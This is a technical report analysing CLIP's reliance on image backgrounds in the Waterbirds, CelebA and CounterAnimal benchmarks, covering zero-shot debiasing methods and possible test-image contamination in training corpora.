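Two hypothetical models recognise birds equally well, with $a = 1.5$. The first has an offset towards "landbird" but is unaffected by the background ($b = 0$, $c = -1.2$). The second has no offset but uses the background ($b = 1.2$, $c = 0$).

| Group | Mean margin | Offset only | Background only |
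|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | $a + b + c$ | 61.8% | 99.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | $a - b + c$ | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Landbirds on land | $a + b - c$ | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | $a - b - c$ | 99.7% | 61.8% |
| Worst group | | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Average, weighted by training shares | | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Average over test images | | 91.3% | 80.7% |

The two models have the same worst-group accuracy, although only one of them has a shortcut. With the weights of Sagawa and colleagues, the model with the shortcut even has the higher average accuracy, because 95% of the weight goes to images whose background matches the label.

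The two models also need different remedies. Adding a constant to the "waterbird" similarity would cancel the offset of the model that ignores backgrounds. Its accuracy would rise from 61.8% to 93.3% on the two waterbird groups and fall from 99.7% to 93.3% on the two landbird groups. For the model that uses the background, such a shift would help one of the groups whose background conflicts with the bird type and hurt the other, so no threshold raises its worst-group accuracy above 61.8%.

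The class-name problem has no separate term. If the word "waterbird" draws the model towards water, the effect appears in $b$ and will change with the wording. A prompt that fits its species badly lowers $a$, and also changes $c$ if it fits one class worse than the other. The possible label errors for towhees and meadowlarks would also partly affect $c$, since they lower the accuracy of both waterbird groups.

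### Fitting the model to published group accuracies

Two of the papers print all four group accuracies, so one can estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$. The estimates here are this report's own calculation and do not appear in the papers. For OpenAI's CLIP in the test by Ranasinghe and colleagues, reading the normal distribution backwards turns the accuracies into margins:

- waterbirds on water, 88.3%: $a + b + c = 1.19$
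- waterbirds on land, 70.1%: $a - b + c = 0.53$
- landbirds on land, 99.1%: $a + b - c = 2.37$
- landbirds on water, 90.5%: $a - b - c = 1.31$

With four equations and three unknowns, the best fit comes from averaging. Adding the four margins and dividing by four gives $a = 1.35$. Subtracting the margins of the two conflicting groups before dividing gives $b = 0.43$, and subtracting those of the two landbird groups instead gives $c = -0.49$. The fitted accuracies are 90.1%, 66.6%, 98.8% and 92.1%, all within four points of the real ones.

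The offset is therefore slightly larger than the background effect. Setting $b$ to zero would raise the fitted worst-group accuracy from 66.6% to 80.5%, and setting $c$ to zero would raise it to 82.1%. The 70.1% figure doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds alone, because a preference for landbirds lowers it about as much.

The fit also shows that the background need not matter more for waterbirds than for landbirds, even though waterbirds lose 18.2 points when they move to the wrong background and landbirds lose only 8.6. A model with a single value of $b$ predicts a similar pattern, because landbirds start so far above zero that the same shift turns fewer of them into errors.

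Ranasinghe and colleagues report two more models, an ordinary CLIP and CLIPpy, both trained on 12 million image-caption pairs. CLIPpy starts from separately pretrained encoders and summarises an image by taking the largest value of each feature over all positions. The fourth model's group accuracies come from Molahasani and colleagues and match their ResNet-50 results.

| Model | Waterbirds, water | Waterbirds, land | Landbirds, land | Landbirds, water | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
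|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, species names | 88.3 | 70.1 | 99.1 | 90.5 | 1.35 | 0.43 | −0.49 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, class names | 59.8 | 38.3 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | −0.88 |
| CLIP, 12 million pairs, species names | 80.2 | 48.1 | 71.7 | 38.8 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| CLIPpy, species names | 76.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.11 |

The background effect is almost the same in the first three models, but their worst-group accuracies are 70.1%, 38.3% and 38.8%. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from how well each model recognises the birds and which answer it favours. The ResNet-50 and the CLIP trained on 12 million pairs have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the worst group is waterbirds on land for one and landbirds on water for the other.

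The close agreement on $b$ is probably partly luck, since it rests on three models. Equal values also don't mean that water shifts the similarities by equal amounts, because $b$ is measured relative to the variation between photographs. The notation in *PRISM* doesn't make clear which conflicting group is which, so the ResNet-50 row uses the more plausible order. The other order would change only $c$. The four accuracies in that row also give a weighted average of 89.2%, not the 92.8% that Molahasani and colleagues report.

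Ranasinghe and colleagues also scored images in an unusual way. They compared each position in the image with the averaged species names, dropped the positions that looked most like "background", and classified what was left. An ordinary CLIP gains little from this because, as they show, it tends to detect the main object at every position. CLIPpy can tell the positions apart, so its small $b$ reflects both its training and a scoring method that suits it.

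### What gains from zero-shot debiasing show

Zero-shot debiasing methods change the prompts, the vectors or the image at test time, but not CLIP's weights. These are the reported results for methods from 2025 and 2026 with ViT-L/14, again as worst-group and average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 27.6 / 88.6 | 47.8 / 90.2 | 74.0 / 80.5 | 83.9 / 85.7 |
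| SegDebias | 45.3 / 84.4 | 71.6 / 88.2 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 81.6 / 85.1 |
| PRISM | 36.4 / 89.3 | 84.2 / 93.6 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 84.0 / 86.9 |
| DAT | 31.9 / 83.7 | 83.3 / 89.6 | 73.4 / 81.2 | 84.9 / 86.5 |

A method can raise worst-group accuracy without reducing $b$, either through a better prompt (a larger $a$) or by balancing the two classes ($c$ closer to zero). In the fit for the ResNet-50, removing the offset alone lifts the worst group from 32% to 67%, while removing the background effect lifts it to 49%. A method could therefore gain 30 points without changing how the model uses the background.

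SAGE changes only the prompt. For each image, it tries 80 templates and uses the one with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarity. Ye and colleagues compared this with choosing a template at random. On ViT-L/14, the random choice accounts for 12 of the 20 points SAGE gains on Waterbirds. Averaged over five backbones, worst-group accuracy is 36.7% with the fixed template, 40.1% with a random one and 44.9% with SAGE. On the ResNet-50, a random template beats SAGE, 45.8% to 41.3%.

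Ye and colleagues' theory doesn't fully support the selection rule either. In their proof, a spurious link makes the wrong class likely and gives the right class a probability near zero, so the gap between them is wide. Yet they argue that a narrow gap identifies biased templates. A wide gap means that the prediction is confident, but the model can confidently label a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. They do find that templates with larger gaps have better worst-group accuracy on CelebA for all five backbones, so the rule may work there for some other reason.

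SegDebias targets the background more directly. Wu and Cai locate the bird or hair with a segmentation model, alter the remaining pixels until the background is equally similar to all class prompts, and then put the bird or hair back. This cancels the scene's pull towards "waterbird" or "landbird", but also any constant preference for one prompt that the background carried, so the gain mixes $b$ and $c$. When they masked out the scene instead, worst-group accuracy reached 56.5%. The further 15 points to SegDebias's 71.6% can't come from removing scenery.

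On CelebA, SegDebias raises worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowers average accuracy by 2.5, but shifting the classification threshold could also produce this pattern. Wu and Cai attribute the lower average to the large share of blond women in the test set, which they put at 49%. According to the published group counts, though, non-blond women make up 49% of the test set and blond women 12%.

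Molahasani and colleagues get the largest gain on Waterbirds without using any images. A language model writes descriptions that combine each class with each background, and they fit a projection of CLIP's vectors to these descriptions. The projection brings together descriptions of the same class in different places, which should reduce $b$, and pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same place, which should raise $a$. The results depend heavily on the language model. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranges from 58.9% with Llama 3.2 to 84.0% with GPT-4o, and the Llama result is well below that of unmodified CLIP.

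DAT (density-aware translation), the method of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, uses more information than the term "zero-shot" suggests. For Waterbirds, it takes 56 reference images from each of the four groups in the training split, 224 in all. For each test image and each group, it computes a number $D$ that measures how isolated the image's vector is among the group's references. $D$ grows as the image looks less typical of the group. DAT then divides the image's similarity to the group's prompt by $D^{\lambda}$.

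The exponent $\lambda$ is 10 on Waterbirds, so small differences in $D$ have a large effect. Suppose an image has similarity 0.27 to one group's prompt and 0.25 to another's, a lead of 8%. If $D$ is 0.8% higher for the leading group, the lead disappears, since $1.008^{10} \approx 1.08$. The answer then depends mostly on which labelled photographs the image resembles. A variant, DAT\*, infers the backgrounds of the references from prompts and uses $\lambda = 1$ on Waterbirds. It still reaches 79.8%, but its reference images are still sorted by their true class.

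The DAT result does show that CLIP's image vectors contain the information needed to classify the birds, and that a couple of hundred labelled examples are enough to extract it where the original prompts had failed. It doesn't show whether the background caused the zero-shot errors, since a balanced set of references would correct an offset or a badly fitting class name just as well. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, where the baseline was already 78.9%, DAT brought no improvement.

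To show that a method reduces reliance on a shortcut, researchers would need to report accuracy for all four groups and compare the method with a simple threshold shift. CLIPpy is the clearest success by that standard, because no threshold shift could improve both conflicting groups as much as it did. On the wrong background, its accuracy dropped by 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds, compared with 32.1 and 32.9 for ordinary CLIP trained on the same amount of data.

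### The case for the benchmarks

None of this means the background effect is an artefact. For OpenAI's CLIP, the drops of 18.2 and 8.6 points are about eight and thirteen times their standard errors, respectively. Land backgrounds make "landbird" more likely and water backgrounds make "waterbird" more likely, and an offset toward one answer can't do both. Waterbirds has birds of each class pasted onto both kinds of scene, so their size and pose should be about the same on either.

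The words "water" and "land" in the class names don't create the effect either, though they may add to it in other studies. Ranasinghe and colleagues used species names, and the fit still gives $b = 0.43$.

Accuracy on Waterbirds also depends on what a CLIP model learns from other datasets. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, without any Waterbirds images, using prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird in the mountain". It did worse than the original CLIP on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A new offset would have raised accuracy on one of these groups and lowered it on the other, so the fine-tuned model seems to rely more on the background, or to recognise the birds less well when the background doesn't help. Kim and colleagues then added a penalty that discourages the model from learning more about backgrounds and textures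 during fine-tuning. Again without training on Waterbirds, they report worst-group accuracy 14.3 points higher and average accuracy 3.0 points higher.

Another reason to keep the plain prompts is that people who use zero-shot classification do type things like "a photo of a waterbird", and few will write out 200 species names or collect reference photographs. If a bird reserve sorts its camera pictures this way and ducks that have walked ashore end up among the landbirds, the error is the same whether the cause is the grass, the word or the offset. Worst-group accuracy is the right measure for this use, as long as the prompt counts as part of the system under test and the score is reported with the exact prompt wording. The reserve would still want to know the cause, because a new threshold would correct an offset but would not stop a model that relies on the grass from misplacing birds.

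## Are the benchmark images already in CLIP's training data?

If a CLIP model was pretrained on a test photograph, its result on that photograph is poor evidence of how it handles new images. No one appears to have published a count of the CUB, Places or CelebA photographs in LAION or a similar corpus. Researchers have checked dozens of other benchmarks and usually found copies of a few per cent of the test images, which changed accuracy by well under one percentage point.

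### Where the photographs came from

The images in CUB, Places and CelebA all came from the web. CUB's images came from Flickr searches for each species, and paid workers checked the results. The images in Places came from searches for scene names on Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities.

LAION and DataComp start from Common Crawl, so they could have picked up such a photograph from its original page or from any blog or news site that reused it with alt-text. OpenAI's corpus has a more direct link to Flickr. Radford and colleagues report that 3.7% of it, about 15 million images, is a filtered part of YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs. This part seems rich in birds. In their tests, a ResNet-50 trained on it alone reached 19.9% zero-shot accuracy on Birdsnap, a benchmark of bird species, while one trained on an equally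 large sample of the full corpus reached 4.5%.

The CUB download page also warns that some of the dataset's photographs are in ImageNet, so the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in the original Waterbirds experiment may also have been trained on photographs of some of the test birds.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds composites, so a web corpus is unlikely to contain many of them. It may still contain the original bird photograph, the original scene, or both. CelebA's test images are ordinary photographs cropped around the face, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

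### What OpenAI found in its corpus

Radford and colleagues could have removed test images before training, but they would have needed to know every future benchmark in advance. They measured the overlap afterwards instead:

1. They trained a network to recognise altered copies of an image and used it to find the closest training images for each test image. They looked at the matches and set a threshold for each dataset.
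2. They split each test set into images with a copy in the corpus and images without one.
3. They subtracted the accuracy on the images without a copy from the accuracy on the whole test set. The difference estimates how much the copies inflated the score.

Nine of the 35 datasets had no detectable overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Accuracy moved by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those changes were statistically significant after correcting for the number of datasets tested.

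The two datasets with the most overlap are the most informative. With $f$ for the share of test images that have a copy and $A$ for accuracy,

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=f\,(A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{clean}})$$

On Birdsnap, $f$ was 12.1% and the overall score rose by 0.6 points, so CLIP was only about five points more accurate on copied images than on the others. On Country211, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, $f$ was 21.5% and the score rose by 0.2 points, so the advantage on copied images was about one point. Radford and colleagues found that the captions of the Country211 copies often didn't mention the place, which suggests that a copy helps little unless its caption contains the answer.

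The 27 datasets with zero-shot scores in the CLIP paper do not include CUB, Places or CelebA, so Birdsnap is the nearest available guide to CUB, though an imperfect one. The detector may have missed copies, and nobody can check 400 million images by hand. The copied images may also be easier or harder than the rest for reasons unrelated to the copying. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, CLIP was about 20 points less accurate on the "copies" because many of them were black frames between scenes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for this reason. With birds, the copies could instead be easier, because people probably repost clear photographs.

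*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) lists CUB among the datasets that may overlap with OpenAI's corpus. It finds no noticeable difference in results between datasets with and without possible overlap. This is weak evidence, because it compares different tasks and doesn't identify any copied images.

### How DataComp removed test images

Gadre and colleagues removed copies of their test images from the pool before anyone trained on it. They used a copy-detection network that had won a competition run by Facebook, and discarded every web image whose vector had a similarity above 0.604 to a test image's vector. At that threshold, 90% of the matches in the competition data were real copies, and the network found 80% of all copies. CLIP's vectors, at a threshold where 90% of the matches were also real copies, found only 2% of them.

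The network flagged about 2.8% of 16.8 billion downloaded images, or roughly 470 million, as matches for test images. The test sets contained about 700,000 images, so each test image had some 670 matches on average. Some test images are no doubt very common on the web, but many of these matches are probably false. The 2.8% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 2.2%, which is a share of the test images, not of the corpus.

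CUB, Places and CelebA were not among the test sets, so the procedure did not protect them. DataComp-1B may even be more likely to include CUB's photographs, because its filtering keeps images that resemble ImageNet's, and some CUB photographs are in ImageNet.

DataComp makes it harder to memorise CelebA because its download tool blurs faces by default. In a check of 3,293 images, the face detector found every clearly visible face in about 91% of the images that had any. However, the hair around a blurred face may still be visible, and CelebA's hair-colour test is about classifying that hair.

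### How to count the copies

A count of the benchmark images in CLIP's training data would start from the original photographs. For Waterbirds, these are the 11,788 CUB photographs and the scenes from Places, since the composites were made for the benchmark. For CelebA, they are the uncropped versions of the 19,962 test portraits, since a website would show the whole picture rather than the face crop. The next step is to compare these photographs with every image in the training corpus, and there are four common ways to do this.

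| Method | What it compares | Copies it misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The exact bytes of the file | Any copy that a website resized or saved again | Practically none |
| Perceptual hash | A short code for the pattern of light and dark | Crops, rotations, added text | Pictures with the same simple layout, such as a bird against a plain sky |
| CLIP vectors | Content and style | Copies resized with a different algorithm, especially those with fine textures | Different photographs of the same species |
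| Copy-detection network | Features that survive common edits | Strongly stretched copies | Very small or nearly blank images |

CLIP vectors are especially unreliable for finding copies of bird images. Radford and colleagues first tried to find copies this way but gave up because different flowers of the same species had almost perfect similarity, while copies of images with fur or stripes sometimes had surprisingly low similarity if different software had resized them. Feathers would presumably cause the same problem as fur and stripes.

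Exact matching also misses near copies. The creators of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny labelled images, removed at most exact duplicates. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near copies in the training set. Other researchers put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the estimate also depends on what counts as a copy.

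*MMATR-X* (2026) reports that a search of a satellite and radar image corpus, using cryptographic and perceptual hashes, found 160 shared images. All were in one benchmark, because the older dataset behind it already had duplicates in both its training and test parts. A benchmark can therefore inherit overlap from an older dataset, as may have happened with CUB and ImageNet.

The main difficulty in searching a web corpus for benchmark images is false matches, because the corpus is so large. Comparing CUB with 400 million images involves about 4.7 trillion pairs. A method that was wrong on only one pair in a hundred billion would still produce 47 false matches, so someone has to inspect the candidates. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports that a search of three web datasets with DataComp's detector and threshold returned 1,195 candidate pairs. Manual inspection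 confirmed copies of only 15 of the 25,417 test images, and removing them changed average retrieval accuracy by at most 0.02 points. *FineVision* (2025) used a similar network to check its training set against 66 test sets, but released the set unfiltered because high similarity doesn't prove that an image is a copy.

A count made today would also miss images that have disappeared. LAION distributes links to images, and by 2023 one research group could download only 377 million images from LAION-400M. Earlier models may have trained on photographs that can no longer be downloaded.

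*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) comes closest to a count of specialised benchmark images in LAION-2B. It describes retrieving LAION-2B images suited to several benchmarks, removing copies of the test images, and then looking for copies of the training images. On average, 1.9% of the retrieved images were too similar to a training image. The search found none for DTD, a texture benchmark, and discarding those found for the other benchmarks hardly affected performance. The result shows that some photographs from specialised benchmarks are in LAION.

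### Retraining CLIP without the closest images

Retraining the model without the copied images can show whether it does better on them because it memorized them or because they are easier. Comparing copied and uncopied images can't show this. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP this way in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* for six test sets that use ImageNet's classes: ImageNet's own validation images, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) and ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions).

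They removed more than copies. For each test image $t$, they found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image, $s_{\text{IN}}(t)$. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with

$$s(t,x)>s_{\text{IN}}(t)$$

for any $t$ in the test set. Afterwards LAION contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet did. The starting point was LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near duplicates, plus ImageNet's training images with simple captions. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each pruned version.

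| Test set | Test images with a near copy in LAION-400M | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 70 (0.14%) | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 (3.1%) | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 297 (1.0%) | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 (0.07%) | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 24 (0.24%) | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
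| ObjectNet | 0 | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |

The counts of near copies are probably too low because they rely on CLIP vectors and a strict threshold. At a similar threshold, Gadre and colleagues missed 98% of the copies in the competition data. Those copies were heavily altered, so ordinary web copies should be easier to find.

Even on ImageNet-Sketch, deleting 8.3 million images from CLIP's training data lowered accuracy by only 5.4 points. The pruned model still scored 44.8%, compared with about 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Copies and close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage on the sketches and almost none of its scores on photographs.

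Mayilvahanan and colleagues also studied CelebA and Waterbirds. They measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M and found that CLIP was more accurate on images with closer neighbours. They did not count copies or retrain the model for these two datasets. The CelebA task was to classify gender, not hair colour.

This correlation is weak evidence of contamination. LAION probably has many photographs of gulls at sea and few of gulls in bamboo forests, so a composite of a gull in a bamboo forest will have a more distant neighbour. It will also be harder to classify for a model that relies on the background. That shortcut could therefore produce the correlation even if LAION contained no CUB photographs.

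### Removing a whole kind of image

The 2023 experiment deleted only the sketches and paintings that were close to a particular test image, so most of them stayed in the corpus. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if all of them were removed. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 12,000 from the test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Using mostly the LAION labels, they trained classifiers to sort the remaining images, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged to it.

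At least 7.9% of LAION-200M images were renditions, as were at least 6.4% of those in the pruned corpus from 2023. Keeping only the clearly natural images left 57 million, called LAION-Natural. A ViT-B/32 trained on these was compared with models trained on 57 million images of other kinds. Images of the wrong type were also removed from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
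|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the corpus, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images was only about 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random sample, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Similarly, OpenAI's paper reports that its corpus contained almost nothing like the handwritten digits of MNIST, and that zero-shot CLIP got 88% of them right, less than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels.

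Mayilvahanan and colleagues count the renditions as contamination because they want to know whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. For a shortcut, the equivalent images would be photographs of ducks on grass. These photographs help determine how strong the shortcut is, so removing them would create a different model with a different shortcut. Only copies of the test images need to be removed. But their result suggests that two CLIP models could score differently on Waterbirds because one corpus has more ducks on grass, even if neither contains any CUB photographs.

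### What copies would do to the group scores

If 12.1% of CUB's images have a copy in OpenAI's training data, the same share as for Birdsnap, the effect on Waterbirds depends on what the model memorized.

If the model has learned from a copied photo that a particular gull is a gull, it may recognise that gull on any background. Ranasinghe and colleagues measured an accuracy of 88.3% for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model always gets the 12.1% of birds with copies right. The birds without copies would then have scored $(88.3-12.1)/0.879=86.7\%$ on water and 66.0% on land. The worst group, waterbirds on land, gains the most from copies because it has the most errors to correct. Copies therefore make the shortcut look smaller: the gap between backgrounds is 18.2 points for all waterbirds but would be 20.7 for those without copies.

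If CLIP were five points more accurate on copied bird images, as on Birdsnap, each group's accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points and the gap between groups would stay the same.

Most of the original CUB photographs of gulls and ducks presumably show them on or near water, so a composite on water looks more like the original than a composite on land does. A model that remembers whole photographs would therefore do better mainly on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy would stay the same, but the gap between groups would widen and make the shortcut look larger than it is.

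If CLIP's training data includes a Places photograph with a caption about a lake, CLIP learns to associate that photograph with "lake". This pushes it toward "waterbird" on every Waterbirds composite that uses the photograph as a background, including those that show a landbird such as a warbler. But CLIP has seen so many other lakes that one more copy should make very little difference.

Captions limit all three effects. Web captions seldom contain "waterbird", so having a copy of a benchmark image in the training data should help CLIP more when the prompts use species names, as Ranasinghe and colleagues' prompts did. The benefit can be small when the caption leaves out the answer, as with Country211.

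On CelebA, CLIP could have seen the whole test photograph in training, but the caption probably gave the celebrity's name and not the hair colour. When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on naming the people in CelebA, their ViT-L/14 picked the right name out of 100 for 59.2% of the images, and out of 2,000 for 42.2%. This doesn't prove that CelebA's photographs are in the corpus, since CLIP could have learned the faces from other pictures of the same people. A name usually indicates a person's gender, while hair colour can change from one film to the next, so memorised portraits might strengthen the gender cue more than the hair-colour label.

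Copies could matter most in the small groups. If 12.1% of the test split's 180 photographs of blond men had copies in CLIP's training data, that would be about 22 photographs. They could raise the group's accuracy by 12 points if CLIP got them all right from memory and would otherwise have got them all wrong. Researchers could check this without retraining by finding the copied photographs, removing them from the test set and recomputing each group's accuracy.

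## How was a benchmark built from CLIP's own errors, and what did it find?

Wang and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal by sorting photographs of wild animals by the backgrounds on which one CLIP model succeeded or failed. The model recognised 67.1% of the animals on its best backgrounds and 37.0% on its worst. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of animals and plants, and not from LAION or any other web corpus. The evidence linking the benchmark to CLIP's training data is therefore indirect, consisting of the model's errors and a count of backgrounds in LAION-5B that the researchers made to check the result.

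### The four construction steps

1. Collecting. The researchers searched iNaturalist for animal names from ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each.
2. Cleaning. By hand, they removed photographs that showed the wrong animal, had damaged pixels or contained several kinds of object. They also removed photographs in which the animal was mostly hidden or took up little of the frame.
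3. Labelling backgrounds. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 labels, such as water, snow, grass, sky, tree, road or indoor. Some labels overlap ("ground" and "earth", for example), and the researchers left out photographs they could not place.
4. Splitting. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified every photograph, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet names with the prompt "A photo of" and the name. The researchers kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs on the best background became the "easy" group, and photographs on the worst became the "hard" group.

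The benchmark has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Taking the latest photographs probably also meant that few of them were in LAION, at least for common animals, whose latest few hundred sightings would be newer than LAION's web crawl.

"Easy" and "hard" are better names for the two groups than "common" and "counter", which the first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), used. The groups reflect where one model did well and badly, and no one counted how common a background was before assigning them. For example, the easy background for scorpions and centipedes is "indoor", which is hardly their typical habitat. Some later work still reads the groups as common and counter, including *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs to test methods for removing a background cue from image vectors and describes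 the common group as animals in their typical habitat.

### The drop for the selecting model

The accuracy drop on CounterAnimal is the accuracy on the easy group minus the accuracy on the hard group. Wang and colleagues compute the drop for each animal and then average over the 45 animals, so each animal counts equally regardless of how many photographs it has. For the model used to choose the groups, the average drop is 30.2 points. It would be 35.1 points if each photograph counted equally instead.

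The table shows six of the animals. The last two columns are for models of the same size that were trained on other data and were not used in the selection.

| Animal | Easy background | Hard background | Accuracy of selecting model, easy / hard | Drop, selecting model | Drop, LAION-2B | Drop, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | Grass | 97.6% / 70.9% | 26.7 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
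| Vulture | Sky | Tree | 87.8% / 41.8% | 45.9 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Flamingo | Water | Sky | 79.7% / 55.5% | 24.2 | 19.0 | 46.6 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | Human hand | 56.9% / 17.0% | 39.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Water snake | Water | Ground | 68.9% / 1.2% | 67.6 | 55.6 | 64.3 |
| Sea lion | Sand | Water | 82.8% / 42.5% | 40.3 | 23.0 | 22.5 |

The polar bear is the paper's main example, but OpenAI's model does nearly as well on grass as on snow there, recognising 93.6% of the bears on grass and all of those on snow. (The paper prints a drop of 16.4 points, but its own accuracies give 6.4.) The selecting model loses more accuracy than OpenAI's on polar bears, but on flamingos OpenAI's model loses almost twice as much as the selecting model.

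Grass is the easy background for 15 of the 45 animals and the hard one for 11, so a general difficulty with photographs on grass wouldn't explain the pattern. It is roughly what one would expect if CLIP links particular animals with particular surroundings.

Other causes could contribute to the drop. The name "water snake" contains its easy background, as "waterbird" does, and on dry ground the model has several other ImageNet snake classes to choose from. A swimming sea lion often shows little more than its head. Two later papers, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), argue that a good part of the drop doesn't come from the background.

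Many of the errors are near misses, since the selecting model ranks the right name first for 37.0% of the hard photographs but among its top five for 71.5%. Cutting the list of 1,000 names to the 20 most easily confused with each animal raised accuracy on the hard group only to 39.4%, so most of the wrong answers come from a short list of similar names.

### How much of the drop is a selection effect

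Choosing the best and worst background after seeing the results exaggerates the difference between them. If a model's true accuracy on some animal is 50% on each of four backgrounds, and each accuracy is measured on 100 photographs, the standard error is five points. The best and worst measured accuracies will then differ by about ten points on average, purely by chance. A five-point threshold would let most such animals into the benchmark.

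The threshold hardly mattered, because the smallest drop among the 45 animals is 10.0 points. Luck could explain a drop of that size, but not the 45.9-point drop for vultures. The average drop of 30.2 points includes only animals that the researchers kept because they showed a drop, so it doesn't estimate how much CLIP loses on a typical animal.

Testing other models helps check whether the drops in accuracy are due to chance. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B is less accurate in the hard group for all 45 animals, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is less accurate for 43 of them. The average drops are 24.2 and 23.5 points. Every CLIP model with reasonable accuracy had a drop, though larger models had smaller ones, so the groups are very unlikely to reflect quirks of a single model. This is a weaker check on whether the drops depend on the particular photographs, because all the models were tested on the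 same ones. A new batch from iNaturalist would be a stricter test.

The selecting model's drop is still about six points larger than those of the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prompt, because the drop fell to 23.5 points when they averaged OpenAI's 80 prompt templates. But averaging also lowered the other two models' drops, to 20.3 and 20.1, so the gap shrank from about six points to about three. The prompt therefore explains around half of the gap, and the rest could come from the particular network or from LAION-400M.

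### Comparison with ImageNet-trained models

Wang and colleagues ran the same photographs through networks trained on ImageNet's labelled images, and the accuracy of these networks fell less between the easy and hard groups. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B falls from 73.2% on the easy group to 53.2% on the hard group, a drop of 20.0 points. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet falls from 85.0% to 75.0%, a drop of 10.0 points. For ViT-B/32, the drops are 24.2 points for CLIP and 15.5 for the ImageNet model. For ResNet-50, they are 23.3 for OpenAI's CLIP and 15.4 for the ImageNet model.

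These results surprised the researchers because CLIP models usually beat ImageNet models on altered versions of ImageNet, such as the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. They concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal and that those correlations are specific to CLIP. The second claim is too strong. If it were true, the ImageNet models would lose little or no accuracy, but the ImageNet ViT-B/32 loses 15.5 points, almost two thirds of what the LAION-2B model loses. Either both kinds of model rely on the same backgrounds, or the hard photographs are harder for all models.

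Wang and colleagues also tested two chat models that accept images, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. They asked each model what the main object was and scored the 20 most easily confused names as possible answers. Accuracy dropped by only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but the models recognised just 48.0% and 40.1% of the animals in the easy group. LLaVA lost a quarter of its easy-group accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, tested with the same 20 names, lost about a sixth, falling from 86.4% to 72.1%. LLaVA's smaller drop in percentage points is therefore not evidence that it is more robust than CLIP.

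### CounterAnimal-I: letting an ImageNet model choose

Like ImageNet-A, CounterAnimal is built from one model's errors, so it tends to favour models of other kinds. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Network | Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
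| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M (chose CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
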